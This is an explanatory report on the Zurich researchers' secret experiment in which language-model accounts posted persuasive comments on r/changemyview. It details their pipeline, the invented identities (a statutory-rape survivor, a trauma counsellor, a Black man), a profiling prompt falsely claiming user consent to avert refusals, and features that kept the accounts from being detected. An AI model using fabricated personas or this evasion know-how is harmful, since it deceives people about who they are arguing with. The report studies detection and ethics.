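# Undisclosed AI persona accounts in the r/changemyview experiment, and how detectable they were

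## What happened on r/changemyview between November 2024 and May 2025

r/changemyview is a discussion forum on Reddit, a website that hosts thousands of such forums, called subreddits, most of them under volunteer moderators. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used it to test how well large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own) can change people's minds. They told neither the forum's users nor its moderators nor Reddit. The models wrote the comments for a few dozen accounts, and many of those comments contained invented details about the writer: one account described surviving statutory rape at 15, another claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The term for such an account here is AI persona account, meaning one whose comments come from a language model but read as those of a human with a particular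 identity.

The forum's users found out about the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the moderators told them. The moderators knew only because the researchers had written to them.

### The forum and its deltas

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, founded r/changemyview in 2013, when he was 17. By the time of the experiment it had nearly four million members. A user, called the original poster or OP, opens a thread by stating a view and inviting others to change it. The OP then has three hours to start replying to the challenges. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the Zurich researchers' unpublished draft of their results, explains that anyone who replies directly to the OP must challenge or question at least one aspect of the view. Replies further down the thread may agree with the OP or argue with other commenters.

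An OP who finds a comment convincing enough to reconsider awards it a delta, named after the Greek letter that stands for change, by typing "!delta" in a reply. The forum displays each user's delta count beside the username, and regulars treat a high count as an honour. The draft reproduces a slightly edited thread in which an OP wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. A commenter pointed out that teachers earn little for their qualifications and hours, and asked why not raise pay for all of them. The OP called this a good argument and gave a delta. A delta can therefore mark a fairly modest shift in view. It records what the OP chose to write that day, and the shift may not last.

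The forum appeals to people who study persuasion because it produces a public record of which comments changed whose minds. Its moderators have helped academics use that record before. One of them told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that they were happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who approached them beforehand.

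The subreddit's rules prohibit bots and undisclosed AI-generated content. The CMV Mod Team restated the ban in *META* (2025), its announcement about the experiment. The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

### From the ethics application to the apology

The project went to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. The committee considered one of them, which involved conversational agents in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with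 the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the committee was notified of the study only "last month", in the spring of 2025, but also that it advised the researchers before they began posting, which fits the 2024 date instead.

The AI persona accounts began commenting in November 2024 and over the next four months joined threads on pit bulls, the housing crisis, diversity programmes and other topics. Software drafted possible replies and chose among them. The researchers say a team member read each comment before it was posted.

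The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a content analysis of the comments that the moderators later released. In the message, they described the study, admitted that it had broken the forum's rule, and provided the draft results and a list of accounts. They apologized for breaking the rule, then immediately argued that the importance of the topic had made the study necessary. They hoped to "debrief" the forum by telling its members that they had been subjects in an experiment. One moderator told The Atlantic that the team seemed surprised by how badly the moderators took it. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. The moderators then complained to the university and delayed their announcement to give it time to respond.

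The moderators published a post on Saturday 26 April, more than a month after the first message. It named 13 accounts that were still active. The moderators locked those accounts' comments against further replies but left them visible so that members could read them in context.

Reddit responded on Monday 28 April through its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, who called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, he announced that Reddit had banned every account connected with the experiment and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team. Lee also wrote that Reddit had not known about the experiment, but Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes him as saying that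 the company had been able to detect "many of these fake accounts". Both statements can be true, because Reddit could catch an inauthentic account without knowing who ran it or why.

The researchers at first defended the work, arguing in the forum that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They abandoned that position after a few days. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, and by 30 April the public link to the draft no longer worked. They also posted what they called a "full and deeply felt apology" to the forum and, as Research Live reports, promised never to use the dataset again. They have stayed anonymous. One of them told a colleague at the university that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

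The experiment ended before the researchers contacted the moderators, according to both The Atlantic and the introduction to Jaidka and Ahmed's paper, although Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that the backlash stopped it. The backlash did stop the study's publication, but nobody on the forum ended the experiment by discovering it.

### The ethics dispute

The moderators' main objection was the lack of consent. OPs had come to argue with other people and became subjects in a trial of persuasion, some of them after a language model had profiled their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. (The profiling instructions, which 404 Media printed, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.) The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics committee had considered to personalised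 and fine-tuned ones without going back to the committee. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that it was the worst case she had seen in internet research. The researchers replied that a realistic test needed people who did not know they were in one, since a malicious operator would not announce himself either, and that no comment had advocated anything harmful. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but it also judged the risks "minimal" and told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their value. The CMV Mod Team answered that unwitting subjects were not necessary, because OpenAI had recently measured the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's threads. That is a good answer for research on persuasion but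 a weaker one for research on detection, because a downloaded thread has no readers who might notice something odd about a live account.

After the story broke, the university announced a detailed investigation and a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. The outcomes of the investigation and of Reddit's legal demands are unclear. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) mention the warning and the bans but no findings or lawsuit.

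### How many accounts, how many comments

Sources differ considerably on the size of the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments, which agrees with the exact total in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, but other counts are far lower.

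| Item | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the experiment | 34 | Jaidka and Ahmed, main text |
| Accounts in the released archive | 33 | Jaidka and Ahmed, dataset statistics |
| Accounts still active at the public announcement | 13 | CMV Mod Team |
| Comments, whole experiment | 1,783 | The Decoder |
| Deltas, whole experiment | 137 | The Decoder |
| Comments in the released archive | 1,532, on 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed |
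| Posts that received a comment, interim count | 1,061 | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| Posts left after exclusions, interim count | 478 | *Can AI Change Your View?* |

The figure of 13 accounts is the easiest to explain. The moderators listed only the accounts that still worked and noted that Reddit had already removed the others. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* treated that list as complete and reported 13 accounts in total. If the correct total is 34, Reddit had removed 21 accounts before the public learned of the experiment.

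The draft's 1,061 posts are an interim count, since the researchers wrote it while the experiment was "still ongoing". They then discarded the 583 posts (55 percent) that somebody had since deleted, leaving 478. Timing may not fully explain why the archive has 1,515 threads, 454 more than the draft's initial count. The draft's observation period already runs into March, and the experiment was over by the 17th of that month. At the draft's average of roughly 265 posts a month, another 454 would have taken more than seven weeks. Perhaps the researchers stopped counting well before they finished writing, or perhaps the accounts posted more often towards the end. The archive also covers five subreddits, so some of its threads presumably come from outside r/changemyview, though Jaidka and Ahmed do not say how many.

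The experiment produced 1,783 comments, but the archive contains only 1,532, and nobody has explained why it is missing 251 comments, about one in seven. The archive is also one account short, but an average account wrote around 52 comments, so the missing account would have had to write nearly five times as many to explain the whole gap. Deletions are another possible explanation. If the lost comments came disproportionately from accounts that Reddit removed early, any later analysis of the archived text would make the accounts look less conspicuous than they were.

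Jaidka and Ahmed cite publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. That range cannot hold for all 34 accounts, because even the minimum would add up to 204 deltas, and the whole experiment earned 137. It would fit the 13 accounts on the moderators' list. The 137 deltas came from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. In their draft, the researchers claim rates of 18 percent for comments that drew on the original poster's personal details, 17 percent for comments that drew only on the post, and 9 percent for comments by a model trained on past delta-winning comments, against 3 percent for human commenters. These rates cover only the 478 posts left after exclusions, which probably explains much of the difference, but outsiders have no good way to check now that the paper has been withdrawn.

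### "Never raised concerns"

Near the end of the draft, the researchers write that throughout the intervention the forum's users "never raised concerns" that AI might have produced the accounts' comments. They take this as a hint that networks of such accounts could "seamlessly blend into online communities". Much of the experiment's reputation for having gone unnoticed comes from this passage.

The sentence is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only users, not Reddit's own systems, which had been removing the accounts. The researchers also drafted it before they had finished posting. Users who suspected an account may have scrolled past it or reported it privately to the moderators, and the researchers would not have known. It is therefore unclear whether r/changemyview's users failed to recognise the AI persona accounts or recognised them without telling the researchers.

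## How the comments were generated and posted

The Zurich researchers built a posting pipeline of programs that took in new threads from r/changemyview and produced one comment for each thread it kept. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the pipeline in a single diagram and caption. Most of the steps served the persuasion experiment. Several probably also removed things that make readers suspect a machine, but this is an inference, because the researchers never removed a step to see whether readers noticed more.

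### From new thread to chosen reply

The first step was to discard any thread that required knowledge of events after December 2023. A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and December 2023 was the earliest cutoff among the models in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, sorted the threads with the help of web searches through Perplexity AI. Without this filter, the accounts would eventually have got a recent event wrong or written as though it hadn't happened, and somebody on a debating forum would probably have pointed it out. The filter presumably also kept the accounts out of many threads about the US presidential election of November 2024, the month they began posting. An operator with a political aim could hardly avoid current events, but could give the drafting models web search too.

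The software then randomly assigned each remaining thread to one of three conditions. In the Generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the Personalization condition, they also received a profile of the OP. In the Community Aligned condition, a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. The researchers balanced the three groups by topic and readability. Random assignment did not disguise individual comments, and it may have left a trace in the accounts' histories. The researchers randomised threads rather than accounts, so if each account posted for all three conditions, its comments came from several models with different writing styles.

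For threads in the Personalization condition, another language model first inferred the OP's profile from their last 100 posts and comments. In the instructions that 404 Media printed, the profile was coarse. Age came in six bands, politics was progressive, conservative or centrist, and the model could answer "unknown" to any item. Only location was free text, with regional slang, local sports teams and hints about time zones as suggested clues. The instructions also included a false assurance that the users had consented, presumably to keep the model from refusing. A profile like this might help a reply avoid a wrong assumption about its reader, such as that a Canadian has American health insurance. It might also create a new cue for detection, since a stranger's comment that fits the OP's age and home town a little too well can seem odd.

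The next program generated 16 candidate replies. For the Generic and Personalization conditions, the researchers used a combination of GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. For the Community Aligned condition, they used a version of GPT-4o with extra training (fine-tuning). All of these models date from 2024 and are old by late 2026, so the experiment cannot show whether readers would find newer models' prose easier or harder to recognise.

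Fine-tuning was the researchers' most direct attempt to make comments sound like a regular user's, matching the forum's "writing style and implicit norms". Outsiders cannot check whether readers found these comments harder to spot than the Generic ones, because the public archive does not label comments by model or condition, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out. The CMV Mod Team similarly complained that using several models for different jobs makes it hard to know what the persuasion findings are about.

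A single-elimination tournament then reduced the 16 candidates to one, with another language model judging the 15 comparisons. The researchers do not specify the judging criterion in the draft, though it was presumably persuasiveness. If every published comment was produced this way, the models wrote about 28,500 replies and the tournaments discarded about 26,700. This selection probably removed many of the failures that most easily reveal a model's authorship, such as refusals and replies that miss the point of the post.

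However, a tournament cannot remove a habit that all 16 candidates share, and length may be one. Jaidka and Ahmed give a median of 226 words for the comments in the archive, and the middle half run from 200 to 256. That range is narrow for dozens of supposedly different people writing on topics from pit bulls to housing, but a reader who sees one such comment in one thread has nothing to compare it with.

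The winning reply went out after a random delay, which the software drew from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10 minutes and a maximum of 180. The expected delay is longer than 15 minutes because the maximum is much further from the centre than the minimum is, but the researchers do not give the spread of the curve, so nobody can calculate how much longer. The delay plausibly kept the comments from appearing inhumanly fast. A model can produce 226 words in seconds, while someone who types 40 words a minute needs nearly six minutes for the typing alone, so ten minutes is quick but believable for a comment of that length. The maximum happens to equal the three hours that the forum gives an OP to start replying, so even the slowest comment could arrive while the OP was likely to be around. An early comment may have a better chance of a delta simply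 because it is early, but the researchers report that their results held when they controlled for this.

### A person read every comment

A member of the team read each comment before it appeared on the forum. The researchers told the moderators that they had not written any of the comments themselves but had checked each one for harmful content, according to the message quoted by Retraction Watch. They later said on Reddit that a researcher had also posted each comment, 404 Media reported. They therefore objected to the word "bots" as "inaccurate and potentially misleading" for accounts under so much human oversight. The draft describes the accounts as "semi-automated", so perhaps the software scheduled each comment and a team member released it.

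Human review probably did more than any other step to prevent detection, although its stated purpose was to prevent harm. Someone checking a comment for harm will also notice if it answers the wrong argument or begins by announcing that it comes from an AI, and is unlikely to post it. The researchers have not said how many comments the reviewers rejected. Rejecting one in a thousand would have made little difference, but rejecting one in ten would have blocked roughly 200 comments, some of which could have exposed an account.

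The reviewers seem to have understood harm rather narrowly, since they approved a comment written as if by a survivor of statutory rape. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a post on his technology blog, Willison (2025) called the material "grade A slop" but acknowledged that humans had at least reviewed it.

The experiment therefore tested machine text that a person had approved, which weakens the draft's warning that botnets could blend into online communities. Much of a botnet's appeal to its operator is that it runs without staff. The researchers cannot easily argue both that human oversight meant their accounts were not bots and that the accounts' success shows what bots can do.

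In the researchers' defence, reviewing comments on this scale takes little time. The accounts produced about 15 comments a day, or some 3,400 words at the median length, which one person can read in a quarter of an hour. The short delays would have been more of a burden, since they required somebody to be on hand at various times of day. A government or company with a small staff could copy the arrangement. The experiment provides very little evidence about thousands of accounts posting unattended.

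### One comment per thread

The figure of 15 a day comes from dividing 1,783 comments by the roughly 120 days of the experiment. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers gave a similar figure in their answers to users. They said the 13 accounts still working after Reddit's early bans averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with 7,000 a day on the whole forum. They must have meant all 13 together, because 10 a day from each account would have come to more than 15,000 over the four months.

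On these numbers, the AI persona accounts wrote between 0.14 and 0.21 percent of the forum's comments, or at most about one in 470. The researchers called this negligible. The share depends heavily on their own figure of 7,000 comments a day. If the forum received 20,000 a day, the share would be under 0.1 percent.

The accounts appeared in a much larger share of threads than their share of comments would suggest. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, uses a collection of r/changemyview threads from before 2016, with 1,260,266 comments on 20,626 posts, or about 61 comments per post. If threads were still that long during the experiment, 7,000 comments a day would mean around 115 new threads a day. The accounts joined about 13 of them, or one in nine. This estimate is rough because it relies on a ten-year-old average, and the true share could easily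 be half or double that. Still, it suggests that a regular who read several threads a day would have come across AI-written comments fairly often without knowing it. The OPs of those threads were even more likely to read them, since the comments addressed their posts and usually arrived early.

Even if the 13 surviving accounts wrote nearly all of the comments, each averaged only a little over one a day. Many people comment that often, so nobody looking at a profile would have suspected automation from the rate alone.

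The accounts also hardly ever returned to a thread. At most 17 of the 1,515 threads in the released archive contain more than one of their comments. Even if all 251 missing comments were also posted in these threads, the average would rise only to about 1.2 comments per thread.

This meant the accounts never had to answer follow-up questions, the test that a false identity is most likely to fail. A reader who doubts that a commenter works at a domestic violence shelter can ask how the shelter decides whom to admit, and then judge the answer. An account's failure to reply is also weak evidence that it is fake, because people often abandon arguments on Reddit. The researchers' diagram has no step for answering a reply, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether an AI persona account could keep up its identity through a real conversation.

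### What the deltas measured

The table adds confidence intervals and rankings to the draft's delta rates, which cover only the 478 posts left after exclusions. The last column shows where someone with that rate would have ranked among users with at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

| Condition | Delta rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users |
|---|---|---|---|
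| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98.7 |
| Personalization | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99.4 |
| Community Aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88.9 |
| Human comments | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | not applicable |

Profiling the OPs gained the researchers almost nothing. If the 478 posts were split evenly between the conditions, the gap between Personalization and Generic is about two deltas. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study with 76,977 participants across three experiments, found something similar. Prompting methods raised persuasiveness by up to 27 percent and post-training (further training of an existing model) by up to 51 percent, while personalisation had a smaller effect.

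The Community Aligned comments came from a single model, fine-tuned on r/changemyview to sound most like the forum's own comments. They earned deltas at about half the rate of the others. This may be because the features that make machine text persuasive are different from those that help it blend in, but the other comments came from a mixture of three models, so style was not the only difference.

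The rates also somewhat overstate how persuasive the accounts were. If none of the 583 dropped posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would have been about 6.6 percent, close to the 7.7 percent for the whole experiment. OPs who stay to argue are probably less likely to delete their posts and more likely to award deltas, so dropping deleted posts would select for the OPs who were easiest to persuade. The draft doesn't make clear whether the researchers applied the same exclusion to the human comments. If they did not, the accounts' lead over humans was smaller than the table shows.

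The researchers' method also favoured the human commenters, because they credited a human comment with a delta if the OP awarded one anywhere in the discussion that followed. People could therefore earn a delta after several exchanges, while the AI accounts nearly always had a single attempt. Despite the doubts about the exclusions, the AI comments seem to have been persuasive.

A delta rewards a convincing argument, so it doesn't show that the OP believed the writer was human. An OP could think a comment sounded like ChatGPT and still give it a delta. The researchers never asked the OPs who they thought had written the comments, so the data can't be used to separate OPs who believed the writer was human from those who had doubts or never considered the question. The same is true of the more than 20,000 upvotes that the researchers cited as a sign of how well the forum had received the comments.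 The lack of a delta doesn't suggest suspicion either, since about 97 percent of human comments don't earn one.

A delta is somewhat stronger evidence that the OP believed the persona was real when the comment relied on an identity claim. An OP who changes their view of sexual violence against men because a survivor described his own experience has presumably accepted that the survivor exists, though they might suspect that he used a chatbot to write his story down. Jaidka and Ahmed coded the archived comments for identity claims but analysed only the text, so it is unknown how many of the 137 deltas went to comments that relied on such claims.

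## The invented identities and how consistent they were

### The identities that moderators and reporters documented

The experiment's best-known comment appeared in February 2025 in a thread about sexual violence against men. The account, flippitjiBBer, wrote as a man who was 15 when a woman of 22 had sex with him, more than twenty years earlier. He said that she targeted several other youngsters, that none of them reported her, and that people told him he was lucky. He said he didn't feel especially traumatised, thought women suffer sexual violence more often and more gravely, and was glad that prosecutors now pursue people like her. 404 Media printed the whole comment, which is about 400 words long, compared with the archive's median of 226. It includes a "lol" and an "uh", and ends with a smiley.

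Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes this narrator as downplaying the trauma of his assault. This helps his argument that men's experiences shouldn't get attention at the expense of women's. A male survivor can say this with an authority that a stranger without his history lacks. He also tells the original poster twice that he agrees, which is odd on a forum where direct replies must challenge the post.

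The account genevievestrome similarly wrote "as a Black man" when it argued that being Black lends itself to playing the victim, and that algorithms and media companies with non-Black owners had made Black Lives Matter famous. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen there how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people.

The CMV Mod Team also listed a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The counsellor and the shelter worker may come from the same comment. 404 Media mentions a trauma counsellor under its headline but quotes only the shelter worker, and Live Science writes of a "domestic violence counselor".

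The moderators chose these examples to show why the experiment was wrong, so they are more dramatic than most. A comment that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce is probably more typical. Its narrator works in tech and objects to a view that he thinks amounts to rule by intellectuals. He says he has met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. The claim is unremarkable, and few readers would think to check it.

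### Characters or one-off claims

The Zurich researchers don't seem to have given each account a biography and kept to it, as an organised propaganda operation might. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes a pipeline in which the drafting models received the post and, in one condition, a profile of the original poster. No step gave the models a profile of the account that would publish the reply, or a list of the personal claims already posted from that account.

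Willison quotes a planned prompt from a document that a commentator named Raphael Wimmer had found. The prompt ruled out deception and lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. It also instructed the model to suit its strategy to the tone of the other person's opinion. This prompt would produce a new narrator for each thread, suited to that thread. The researchers may have changed the wording before they began, but the published comments look consistent with the planned prompt.

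Two other parts of the pipeline could have encouraged invented identities. If the model that judged the 16 candidate replies rated vivid personal stories above abstract arguments, the tournament would have raised the share of comments with identity claims. The fine-tuned model was trained on comments that had earned deltas, some of which must have contained real people's accounts of their lives. A model can learn from these that persuasive comments often begin by saying who the writer is, but it has to invent those details. The rambling, jokey style of the abuse comment would fit the fine-tuned model, but the archive doesn't record which model wrote each comment.

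If each comment had a new narrator, an account's claims should eventually contradict one another. Some contradictions appear within a single comment. In a comment about immigration that Willison quotes, the account markusruscht describes a Hispanic wife and her relatives in such detail that the family history stops making sense.

| Account | Claims that sit badly together | Could a real person reconcile them? |
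|---|---|---|
| markusruscht | His wife's parents immigrated from El Salvador and spoke very little English; her mother was born just inside the US border | Yes, if the mother grew up in El Salvador and came back later |
| markusruscht | Everyone in the wife's family who moved to the US did so legally; her father got amnesty in 1993 | Only because the comment names him as an exception |
| flippitjiBBer | Everybody kept quiet about the abuse; everyone called the boys lucky | Yes, if friends knew and adults did not |
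| genevievestrome | The username contains a woman's first name; the narrator is a man | Yes, since usernames need not match their owners |

The mother's birth is the strangest detail. El Salvador has no border with the United States, so the grandmother would have had to cross Guatemala and Mexico during what the comment calls a high-risk pregnancy. The model may have given a Salvadoran family a story it had learned from stories about Mexican families. A researcher read this comment before it was posted, and people following the thread read it afterward.

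None of the combinations in the table is impossible. Real people garble their in-laws' immigration history, and survivors of abuse often describe it in conflicting ways. Contradictions therefore become persuasive evidence of an invented identity only as they accumulate. Carelessness could explain one strange claim much more easily than four unrelated careers in one profile.

Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person identity claims in 657 archived comments, or about 20 such comments per account, which left plenty of room for contradictions. Twenty claims make 190 pairs. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of conflicting, independently of the others, an account with 20 claims would have about an 85 percent chance of containing at least one conflict. The real figure depends on how specific the claims were, since a birthplace or a stated age can conflict with far more claims than "I work in tech"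 can. The archive identifies the author of each comment, so anyone with the data could sort an account's claims by date and count the conflicts. Jaidka and Ahmed coded each comment separately and report no results by account.

Since the accounts almost never posted twice in a thread, readers rarely saw these claims side by side unless they opened a profile.

### How many comments contained identity claims

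Jaidka and Ahmed counted the claims by giving the 1,532 comments one at a time to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, with written definitions of what to look for. The model returned labels for each comment and quoted the exact words as justification. The table gives the results for identity and rhetoric. A comment can have several labels.

| Label | What it covers | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
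| Identity adoption | First-person claims to a demographic, professional or experiential identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Identity targeting | References to the other person's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Either of these | | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| External authority | Laws, studies, reports and other outside sources | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Experiential authority | First-person claims from direct experience | 991 | 64.7% |
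| Social expectations | What a wider group supposedly believes | 238 | 15.5% |
| Institutional authority | A position in an organisation | 99 | 6.5% |
| Credentials | Education, training or professional expertise | 59 | 3.9% |
| Forum authority | The forum's own rules and norms | 2 | 0.1% |
| Negative alignment | Disagreement, correction or reframing | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Positive alignment | Concession or partial agreement | 1,112 | 72.6% |

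Only 59 comments relied on training or expertise, fewer than two per account on average, even though the trauma counsellor received so much attention. The accounts mostly claimed to have seen or lived through something, which is a safer lie because other users can't check a stranger's anecdotes. When an account claims to be a lawyer, users can ask it about the law, and any real lawyer in the thread can judge the answers.

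The gap between experiential authority and identity adoption is harder to interpret. At least 334 comments had the experiential label without the identity one, even though people who report direct experience usually reveal something about who they are. Some of these comments may contain remarks like "I've seen this happen", which reveal very little about the speaker. The coding model may also have applied the experiential label too broadly. Jaidka and Ahmed print the openings of two comments it labelled experiential, one on school detention and one on immature young adults. Neither opening contains a first-person statement, though one may appear later in the comment. The share of comments that contain an identity claim could be from 43 percent to 65 percent or more, depending on how strictly one defines the term.

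The figure for identity targeting probably overstates how often the accounts addressed the OP's own identity. The label is defined as a reference to the other person's characteristics, but the published examples include "Teenagers", "American tourists" and "Abrahamic faiths", which are groups under discussion. Comments about politics and religion will often mention such groups whether or not anyone has profiled the OP. If the three experimental conditions were equally common in the archive, only about 510 of its comments came from a model that had seen a profile, but 707 have the label.

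Jaidka and Ahmed checked these labels much less thoroughly than the published agreement scores might suggest. For identity, they reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found "no systematic labeling errors", but gave no error rate. Even with no errors among the 50 positives, the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. For authority and alignment, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on similar material. The model that did the coding comes from the same family as Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote some of the comments, and nobody has checked whether this affected the labels.

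The high agreement scores come from a separate part of the study, which looked for eight reasoning errors that an argument might contain or encourage. Two people reviewed the model's labels for 400 cases. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree), was 0.835, and the model's agreement with them was 0.895 and 0.920. These figures are probably too high, for two reasons. The raters corrected the model's labels instead of labelling the comments from scratch, so the model's choices may have influenced them. Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same cases to revise their definitions, and they acknowledge that the model would probably do worse on new cases.

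The most common of these errors, appearing in 43.8 percent of comments, was the availability heuristic, which means treating a vivid case as evidence that something happens often. Invented experience makes this error easy, since a model can make up whatever vivid case would support the argument. The abstract particularly emphasizes confirmation bias, but that label appears in only 24.4 percent of comments, fifth of the eight.

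### Whether the accounts argued differently from people

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts "inverted" the normal pattern of argument on r/changemyview. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. The rest relied on experience more often than on outside sources, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The AI persona accounts claimed authority in nearly every comment, cited outside sources more than experience, and disagreed more often than they agreed.

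The paper's figures indicate that the accounts claimed personal experience more often than people did, although the abstract's description of a heavier reliance on citation "over experiential grounding" could suggest the opposite. If most human comments make no claim to authority, fewer than half can contain a claim from experience, compared with 64.7 percent of the accounts' comments. The accounts also cited outside sources more often than people did, and that difference was larger. Looking for comments without personal stories would therefore have been a poor way to find the machine-written ones.

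"Inverted" is also too strong a word for the alignment results. Disagreement appeared in 93.3 percent of the accounts' comments and agreement in 72.6 percent, so most comments contained both. The forum's rule about direct replies explains much of the disagreement. If the human figures include replies further down a thread, which are exempt from that rule, the accounts would look more adversarial than human commenters even if both behaved the same way in the same position.

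Length also complicates the comparison. A 226-word comment has more room for a citation and an anecdote than an 80-word one, and the labels record only whether a comment contains each feature, not how much of the text it takes up. If the human comments in the earlier studies were shorter, part of the difference comes from length alone. Those studies also used different threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison with human replies in the same threads is still needed.

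The near absence of appeals to the forum's own norms may be the most interesting contrast. Only two of the 1,532 comments made one, whereas earlier research found such appeals among the ordinary kinds of authority that people on the forum use. Regulars know the rules and remind each other of them. The drafting models were given a single post and had no other exposure to the forum, except that the fine-tuned one had been trained on its successful comments. The absence of such appeals is useless for judging a single comment, because many human comments don't mention the rules either.

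The freedom to invent experiences may also have affected the experiment's main result. In an update to his post, Willison suggested that the researchers might have shown only that debaters who can fabricate a life story, whether human or AI, do better than those who stick to the truth. Some human commenters also lie, but an honest one can draw only on their own life, which often contains nothing relevant to the thread. Testing Willison's explanation would require a condition in which the models could not invent experiences, and the researchers describe no such condition.

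### Stock phrases

Patterns of phrasing also become noticeable when one reads several of the comments together. Jaidka and Ahmed print the openings of 13 comments as examples of their labels. One begins with "Have you considered" and raises an unwelcome implication of the OP's view. Another begins with "Your argument overlooks", and a third describes the OP's understanding as oversimplified before introducing "a few key points". Four of the 13 use "actually", as in a claim that Costco's chicken seasoning is "actually perfect". Six use a spaced hyphen in place of a dash.

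Anyone who already knows that a language model wrote these comments will notice whatever they have in common, and people also write "actually" and "have you considered" when they argue online. The sample thread in *Can AI Change Your View?* includes the question "Have you considered how this would affect student perception?", and the researchers don't identify who wrote it. A phrase is a useful sign only if it is much more common in the accounts' comments than in human replies to similar posts. Thirteen openings are not enough to establish that, especially since two academics chose them to illustrate something else.

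The brisk debating formulas are also unevenly spread, and are absent from both the abuse comment and the quoted passage about the Salvadoran family. The comments with the most elaborate invented lives may therefore have been among the hardest to recognise by style, though two examples are too few to be confident of this.

### How well models hold a persona when they have one

The researchers apparently never asked the language models to play a consistent character, so even if the accounts often contradicted themselves, that would not show that models cannot do it. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, used threads from r/changemyview to test models that were given a character to play.

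He wrote eight personas, each with a political ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction to agree, disagree or take some other stance. One was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Four small models that run on consumer hardware each replied as every persona to 180 threads. In one mode the model answered the original poster, and in the other it answered the human comment that had changed the poster's mind, so it had to argue against a strong opponent. The two modes produced 11,520 replies.

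A language model, Qwen3-30B, judged every reply. It gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for how well the style, tone and political stance matched the persona, and their average is what Olejnik calls persona fidelity:

PF = (style + tone + stance) / 3

He also calculated an ideology adherence score, which runs from 0.9 to 4.6:

IAS = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence measures how well a reply's content matches the ideology, and intensity measures how forcefully the reply expresses it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains typical cues, such as nationalist themes for a far-right persona, and 0 otherwise.

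Olejnik reports that the personas stayed remarkably stable across contexts and that the choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, their replies became more strongly ideological and more extreme. Part of that increase could come from intensity alone, since a reply whose intensity rises from 2 to 5 gains 0.9 points on the ideology score even if its content fits the persona no better.

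Keeping a consistent voice is also much easier than keeping a consistent biography. Olejnik scored style, tone and stance, not biography. The personas had an age and a gender, but he did not test whether the replies matched them, and his instructions prohibited personal names and affiliations. A model could claim to be a nurse in one thread and a plumber in the next and still receive full marks in both. The replies were also short, with a target of about 300 characters compared with a median of 1,443 in the Zurich archive, which left little room for the kind of family history that markusruscht was inconsistent about. Qwen3-30B judged the replies of four models, including its own.

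These personas also did not have to stay consistent through a conversation. The longest exchange had three turns: the post, the winning human comment and the model's reply. The winning comment came from an old dataset, so its author could not respond. The model started every reply from a fresh copy of the persona's description, so what it had said in earlier threads could not affect the reply.

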